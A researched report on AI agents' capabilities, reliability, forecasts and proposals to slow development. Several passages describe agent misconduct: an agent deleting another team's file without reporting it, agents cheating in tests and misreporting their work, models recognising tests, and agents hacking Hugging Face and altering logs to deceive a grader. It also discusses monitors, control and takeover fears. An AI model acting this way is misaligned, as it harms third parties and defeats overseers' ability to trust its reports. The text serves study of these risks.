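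Part of this gap comes from whose working time is being estimated. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while a company's own engineers already know the code. Naam cites an estimate that experts in a field can be up to ten times faster, so a task that takes a newcomer 160 minutes might take a member of the team 16. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, the remaining gaps are 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, or about two doublings. At the pace of METR's trend up to early 2026, models would close them in eight to ten months. But a tenfold speedup is the top of the range, and an AI system's estimate of how long a task takes may not match the time either kind of worker would need.

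Ambiguous requests account for another part. METR checks that its tasks can be done, whereas a busy researcher may ask for something unclear or impossible. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and for faults in the agents' tools, but a small error in this adjustment would greatly change the result. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's tasks. If a tenth of the tasks had been impossible, it would have needed to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its horizon would have dropped to about 8 minutes. Its 50% horizon would have fallen proportionally less, from 289 minutes to about 197.

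OpenAI's percentages show the same contrast. The next table shows the results of fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two success rates, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
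| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Both estimates are uncertain because two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Naam is probably right that high reliability on real tasks is improving slowly. His broader claim that the charts are wrong about growth is weaker, because the companies' data could agree with the charts at a 50% success rate.

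METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than real jobs, and Naam credits it with understanding the difference between newcomers and experts. METR and Naam differ on reliability. OpenAI's data suggest that the 50% and 80% horizons may grow at different rates on delegated work, although they grew at similar rates on METR's tasks. To settle the question, a company could time outside engineers on a sample of its delegated tasks, using METR's method. It would have to remove the impossible tasks before comparing the results.

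### Work graded by an employer's standard

Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the results against a list of requirements for each task that an employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over to AI. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

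Work that scores 65% still fails, because Epoch AI would reject it or send it back for revision. The missing 35% may be the hardest part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to copy, but it made a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a simple one.

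In November Hong reported a test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. No model met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own work would not have solved the problem.

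The test covers a small range of tasks from one research organisation, and its standard is high. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre, so a less demanding employer might have accepted some of the work. Epoch AI had removed one task because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models master them makes AI look less useful than it is across the whole job.

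AI agents failed in similar ways at office work outside research earlier in the year. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from simulated projects that last several weeks. The agents have to find what they need in thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. In June, Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. Those mistakes are harder for a reviewer to spot.

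Agents have also tried to carry out whole research projects. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment by researchers from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

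The agents read the literature, set up computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They did badly at deciding which ideas deserved more time and when to give up on one. Neither agent spent half its budget, and one stopped seven hours early. They asked several automated reviewers for comments, then gave too much weight to the most lenient one. Two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers who have already answered a question themselves may be hard to please. Still, a larger budget would not have helped these agents, since they did not spend what they had.

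### Do people finish sooner with AI?

An agent that fails half the time can still save a person work, so its success rate alone does not determine its value. Controlled trials measure the benefit by allowing AI for only some people or some tasks and comparing the results.

In METR's early-2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each, and AI slowed them by about a fifth. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new participants took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

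METR considered even these results unreliable, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. AI would probably have helped most on those tasks, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. METR concluded that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were poor evidence of how much.

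Two well-known experiments in 2023 tested AI assistance in work outside software. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave short writing tasks to 453 professionals. Those who could use ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with AI worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a business problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

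These trials tested much weaker systems than those on sale in December 2026, so the gains they measured are out of date. But the consultants' mistakes are still relevant, because with any system a person has to recognise a convincing wrong answer before they can correct it.

### How often agents cheat

Some failures are hard to notice because the agent has found a way to appear successful. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this if the grader accepts shortcuts. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its measurements in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. They cover 25 scenarios, and each model repeats every variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished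 without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the figures for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

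These percentages apply to situations that offer a chance to cheat, and many tasks offer none. But Gray Swan points out that agents meet such chances many times a day. With 50 chances a week, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once every two and a half weeks, Fable 5.2 twice a week and Gemini 3.8 Flash 31 times a week.

GPT-6.2 Astra's reports still need checking, despite its low rate. According to OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described their work. GPT-6.2 Astra can sometimes recognise a test, so it might also behave worse in ordinary use than in Gray Swan's scenarios. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would reward, which may differ from what the user wanted.

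Long research projects give an agent many more opportunities to misreport something. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon University test in which nine models each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems. About 114 of the 135 papers failed a scientific integrity check, most often because they described work the model had not done. Claude Opus 5.5 had 11 of its 15 papers fail, though it cheated in only 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and also wrote the most that passed. Human scientists agreed with its judgements of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact number of failures is uncertain.

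### What checking costs

If someone has to review every attempt, the average cost of a finished task is

(cost of an attempt + cost of review) / success rate.

The dollar amounts in this example are illustrative, and the success rates are OpenAI's. Each attempt costs $5 for the model, plus the cost of review. For two-to-four-hour tasks, with $20 of review and a 46% success rate, a finished task costs $25/0.46, or about $54. For inference code, with $75 of review and a 25% success rate, it costs $80/0.25, or $320, almost six times as much at the same model price.

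The calculation assumes that review catches every failure and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. The second assumption is often too generous, because agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. It may be more realistic to assume that an engineer takes over after one failed attempt. Without AI, a three-hour task costs $360 at $120 an hour.

| | Easier to check | Harder to check |
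|---|---|---|
| Attempt and review | $25 | $80 |
| Success rate | 46% | 25% |
| Average cost if the agent keeps trying | $54 | $320 |
| Average cost if an engineer takes over after one failure | $219 | $350 |
| Cost if the engineer does it all | $360 | $360 |

The agent saves 39% on the first task and only 3% on the second if the engineer takes over. A small increase in review time would erase the 3% saving. But if automatic tests cut the cost of review to $1, a finished task would cost only $13 at a 46% success rate. This is one reason agents are so useful for programming that has good tests.

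Careless review can make an agent look cheaper than it is. If a reviewer of the first task misses a fifth of the failures, the apparent cost per accepted task falls from $54 to $44 because the reviewer accepts more attempts. But 19% of the accepted work is faulty. If each missed fault later costs $1,000 to fix, the real cost averages about $234.

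## How far could the power of deployed systems grow?

On tests with clear goals, AI agents could complete month-long tasks by 2027 or 2028 if recent trends continue. They could take years longer to reach that point in ordinary work, where they are less reliable. The dates depend on whether companies can keep getting more chips, electricity and money, and on how much AI speeds up its own development. Some of the people who build the strongest models now want to slow that development.

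### What continued growth needs

Chip supply is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Training compute has grown fivefold a year. At those rates, the largest run's share of new chips doubles every year, so if it were 3% today, it would be 96% in five years. Longer training runs would postpone the problem but also delay each new model, so growth in training compute will probably slow.

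Second Thoughts reported in May 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Part of the early growth was a one-off, because factories could switch quickly from making game chips to making AI chips. Once manufacturers have switched most of the production they can, making more AI chips will require new factories.

The largest data centres draw almost a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. They take about two years to build, so most of the largest sites that will open by the end of 2028 must already be planned or under construction. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have computing capacity equal to 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, about 2.5 times as much as Colossus 2, the largest site today. That growth is slower than fivefold a year, so companies may have to spread their biggest training runs over several sites.

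Local opposition could slow construction further. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Developers can still build elsewhere, so these votes are more likely to delay projects and raise their costs than to stop growth nationally.

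Companies also have to pay for this before they know what it will earn. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue for the quarter was $17 billion. Matching the commitments would take 13 years of revenue at that level, or less than two years if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it had just done. Anthropic's plans therefore depend heavily on continued fast growth.

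Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* reports that an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, but AI companies could still do it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

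Training data for long projects may be harder to get than text was, because there is no ready-made collection of month-long projects with reliable judgements of how well each went. Letting agents practise on such projects is also slow. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person needs about 17 hours to attempt a task that takes a person a month of work (167 hours). DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, which would last about 20 years at 17 hours a step. Developers can avoid much of this delay by grading parts of a project or training on shorter tasks, but only if the skills carry over to long projects.

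Better methods require ideas and experiments. More AI researchers can propose more ideas, but they have to share the available chips to test them. They also need to choose which ideas are worth testing, an ability often called research taste.

### From one-hour tasks to month-long tasks

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from a one-hour time horizon to a 167-hour one takes 7.4 doublings (log₂ 167). That would take about 2.5 years if each doubling takes four months, and 4.3 years if each takes seven.

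Lambert, in a lecture on evaluating models, credits the seven-month figure to a 2025 METR study by Kwa and colleagues, which went back to models from 2019. More recent data support a faster rate. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. METR's revised tasks had shown a faster trend, and newly tested models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had continued it. The recent rate is probably the better guide to the next year or so, but a slower one becomes more likely if growth in compute slows.

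The starting point matters as much as the rate. The table starts from METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview and from the horizons implied by OpenAI's records of delegated research.

| Starting time horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7.4 | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 16 hours (Mythos Preview, 50% success) | 3.4 | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
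| 2 hours 13 minutes (OpenAI's tasks, 50% success) | 6.2 | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's tasks, 80% success) | 9.3 | 3.1 years | 5.4 years |

METR published the 16-hour result in May 2026, so models would reach month-long tasks of the kind METR tests between mid-2027 and spring 2028. On OpenAI's delegated work, they would reach 80% success between late 2029 and early 2032. Even those dates may be too early, because the 80% horizon hardly moved between March and October.

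All these dates assume a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes four months, the time horizon grows from an hour to a month in 22 months if each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in 41 months if each takes 10% longer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that people disagree strongly about whether each doubling should take less time than the last. No one knows what time horizon, if any, would let a company replace its programmers.

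### Forecasts for the next few years

In OpenAI's November post, Jakub Pachocki says that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in rapid succession as soon as 2027, mainly because OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics so suddenly. Deep learning researchers have also missed simple ideas for years, so a capable AI might find many of them quickly. He acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, which weakens the comparison.

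OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its September post *Research acceleration*. This is a target rather than a forecast, although OpenAI said at the same time that it had met its earlier goal of an automated "research intern".

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster progress. It is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up, even if they were the world's best. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

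METR's assessment of Anthropic was their main reason for bringing the dates forward. They calculate that it implies AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, limited to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
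| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of their own productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent because most rely on recent information from Anthropic. The group's earlier predictions also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

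Paul Christiano helped develop the training of AI from human feedback and sits on OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he said there was a reasonable chance that within six months AI would cause a disaster that killed very many people or overthrew the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading, as Forbes Australia reports in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). There is good evidence that models sometimes game their graders, but it is much less clear whether they will soon be able and inclined to seize power.

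Mother Jones reports that most people who worry about such risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He considers the shift towards earlier dates broadly right but worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks forecasters should have made a large part of that shift months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already described how fast they were moving.

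Those who expect slower change give several reasons. Naam argues that forecasters extrapolate from tidy tests, while agents' reliability in real research improves much more slowly. Lee points out that most jobs involve other people and changing goals, and that people may not agree on whether the work was done well. Construction also takes years. A business that wants to hand over month-long projects has to decide what access to give an agent and who will answer for its mistakes.

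Slow adoption by businesses would do little to stop AI companies from automating their own research, because AI companies control the tools and don't need customers' approval. Naam's evidence is harder to dismiss because it comes from that research. It makes a superhuman AI researcher seem unlikely in early 2027, but it doesn't rule one out by 2028, especially if agents' reliability jumps as their mathematical ability did.

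### The feedback argument

Forecasts of the fastest growth are based on recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces still better AI. But research also gets harder as people and machines use up the easier ideas, so the loop does not have to accelerate.

Suppose the first doubling of AI software's efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling lets AI do twice as much research. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second will take 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and the third 6.75 months. Any number of doublings would take less than 48 months in total, so progress would become explosive within four years unless something stopped it. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much research as the last, the first three will take 12, 15 and almost 19 months, and progress will slow down.

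A shortage of chips for experiments could also stop the loop from accelerating progress. Under the formula in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, doubling AI's labour with the same number of chips makes research only 1.46 times as fast. In the first example, the second doubling would then take 12 × 1.5/1.46 = 12.3 months instead of 9, slightly longer than the first doubling. More chips, or experiments that need less compute, could restore the acceleration.

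The loop can also stall on work that AI does badly. Anthropic estimates that since August Claude has led 26% of its AI research and development and taken part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). If AI did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research and development overall would be only 1.35 times as fast. For the loop to become explosive, AI has to take over far more of the work, including decisions about which experiments are worth running. Companies also have to be able to trust its results, which is difficult if a model sometimes does worse work without indicating it.

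METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Second Thoughts describes a separate commercial loop in which the leaders' success brings them investment, customers and talented staff, which help them fund and build the next model. This loop does not require AI to do research, but it could weaken if investors lost confidence.

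### What growth would mean for deployed systems

An agent that could work for a month without help would have to be far more dependable than today's. An agent with a one-hour time horizon at 50% success has a 50% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake in an hour's work. With a 167-hour horizon, about a month of work, the chance would fall to about 0.4% per hour, assuming that every hour is equally risky. A user could then hand over a whole project instead of checking every step, but might not discover a mistake until weeks of work depended on it.

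Infobae reports that Anthropic has already had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working at the same time. Its monitors checked over a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. The low rate is encouraging, but it does not show how many harmful decisions the monitors missed. At the same rate, ten times as many agents would produce ten times as many cases for people to investigate.

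In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Agents could read the literature, design experiments and analyse the results in parallel, though new treatments would still need clinical trials.

The same abilities can do harm even if nobody intends it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on cybersecurity tasks. The agents communicated through a shared software repository and together hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, because they believed it held some of the answers. They then altered the records of their actions to deceive the automated grader, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. The damage was minor, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a lasting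 network of hijacked computers. That is a guess about future models, but the incident shows that agents can coordinate an attack without being asked to.

### Proposals to slow development

Amodei's essay cites this incident and the recent acceleration as his two reasons for "pacing" AI development. He does not want to stop training models. He wants companies to take enough time to make each one safe, and he proposes three steps:

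1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI might go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could now greatly reduce the danger.

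Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the plan, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. The White House did back outside evaluators later that month.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would include speed limits on self-improvement. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If a company finished a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would take up 16% of the time in which that model could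 help build the next one, and a 90-day wait would take up all of it.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either measure. Anthropic set the original pretraining date, decides when its security is good enough, and decides which research counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the wait. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think slowing down is not enough and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. The American Conservative warns instead that costly rules would protect large companies from smaller competitors.

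The other main objection to slowing down is China. Amodei accepts that democratic countries cannot slow down by more than their lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that lead at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. Slowing American companies would therefore slow Chinese ones somewhat too. But Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer.

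### Should pretraining loss set the limit?

Pachocki proposes that developers limit AI development by agreeing on a level of loss, together with other measurements, and not going below it until they have met a specific safety goal. One possible goal is a replacement for the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. After meeting the goal, they would agree on the next limit. A limit on loss has an advantage over one on training compute, because companies could stay under a compute limit while using better methods to train much stronger models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by a METR employee that makes a similar point.

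Kaplan shares Pachocki's aim but, according to IT之家's summary, has three objections to using loss this way. First, reinforcement learning can make a model much stronger without changing its loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, companies could manipulate the measure once limits depended on it. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a flawed grader can teach a model to chase scores.

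Some evidence from Anthropic fits the third objection. Its larger models scored better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). If companies made up for smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, the resulting models might be less safe. But Kaplan cautions that more capable models are also better at recognising tests, so their scores may make them look safer than they are.

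According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements. These are a capability score taken after all training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Auditors inside the companies would verify them. Together the measurements would catch a model like o3, but developers can train for benchmarks, a model may hide its abilities in a test, and METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. An agreement that set the limit at a twofold speed-up would need a much more precise estimate.
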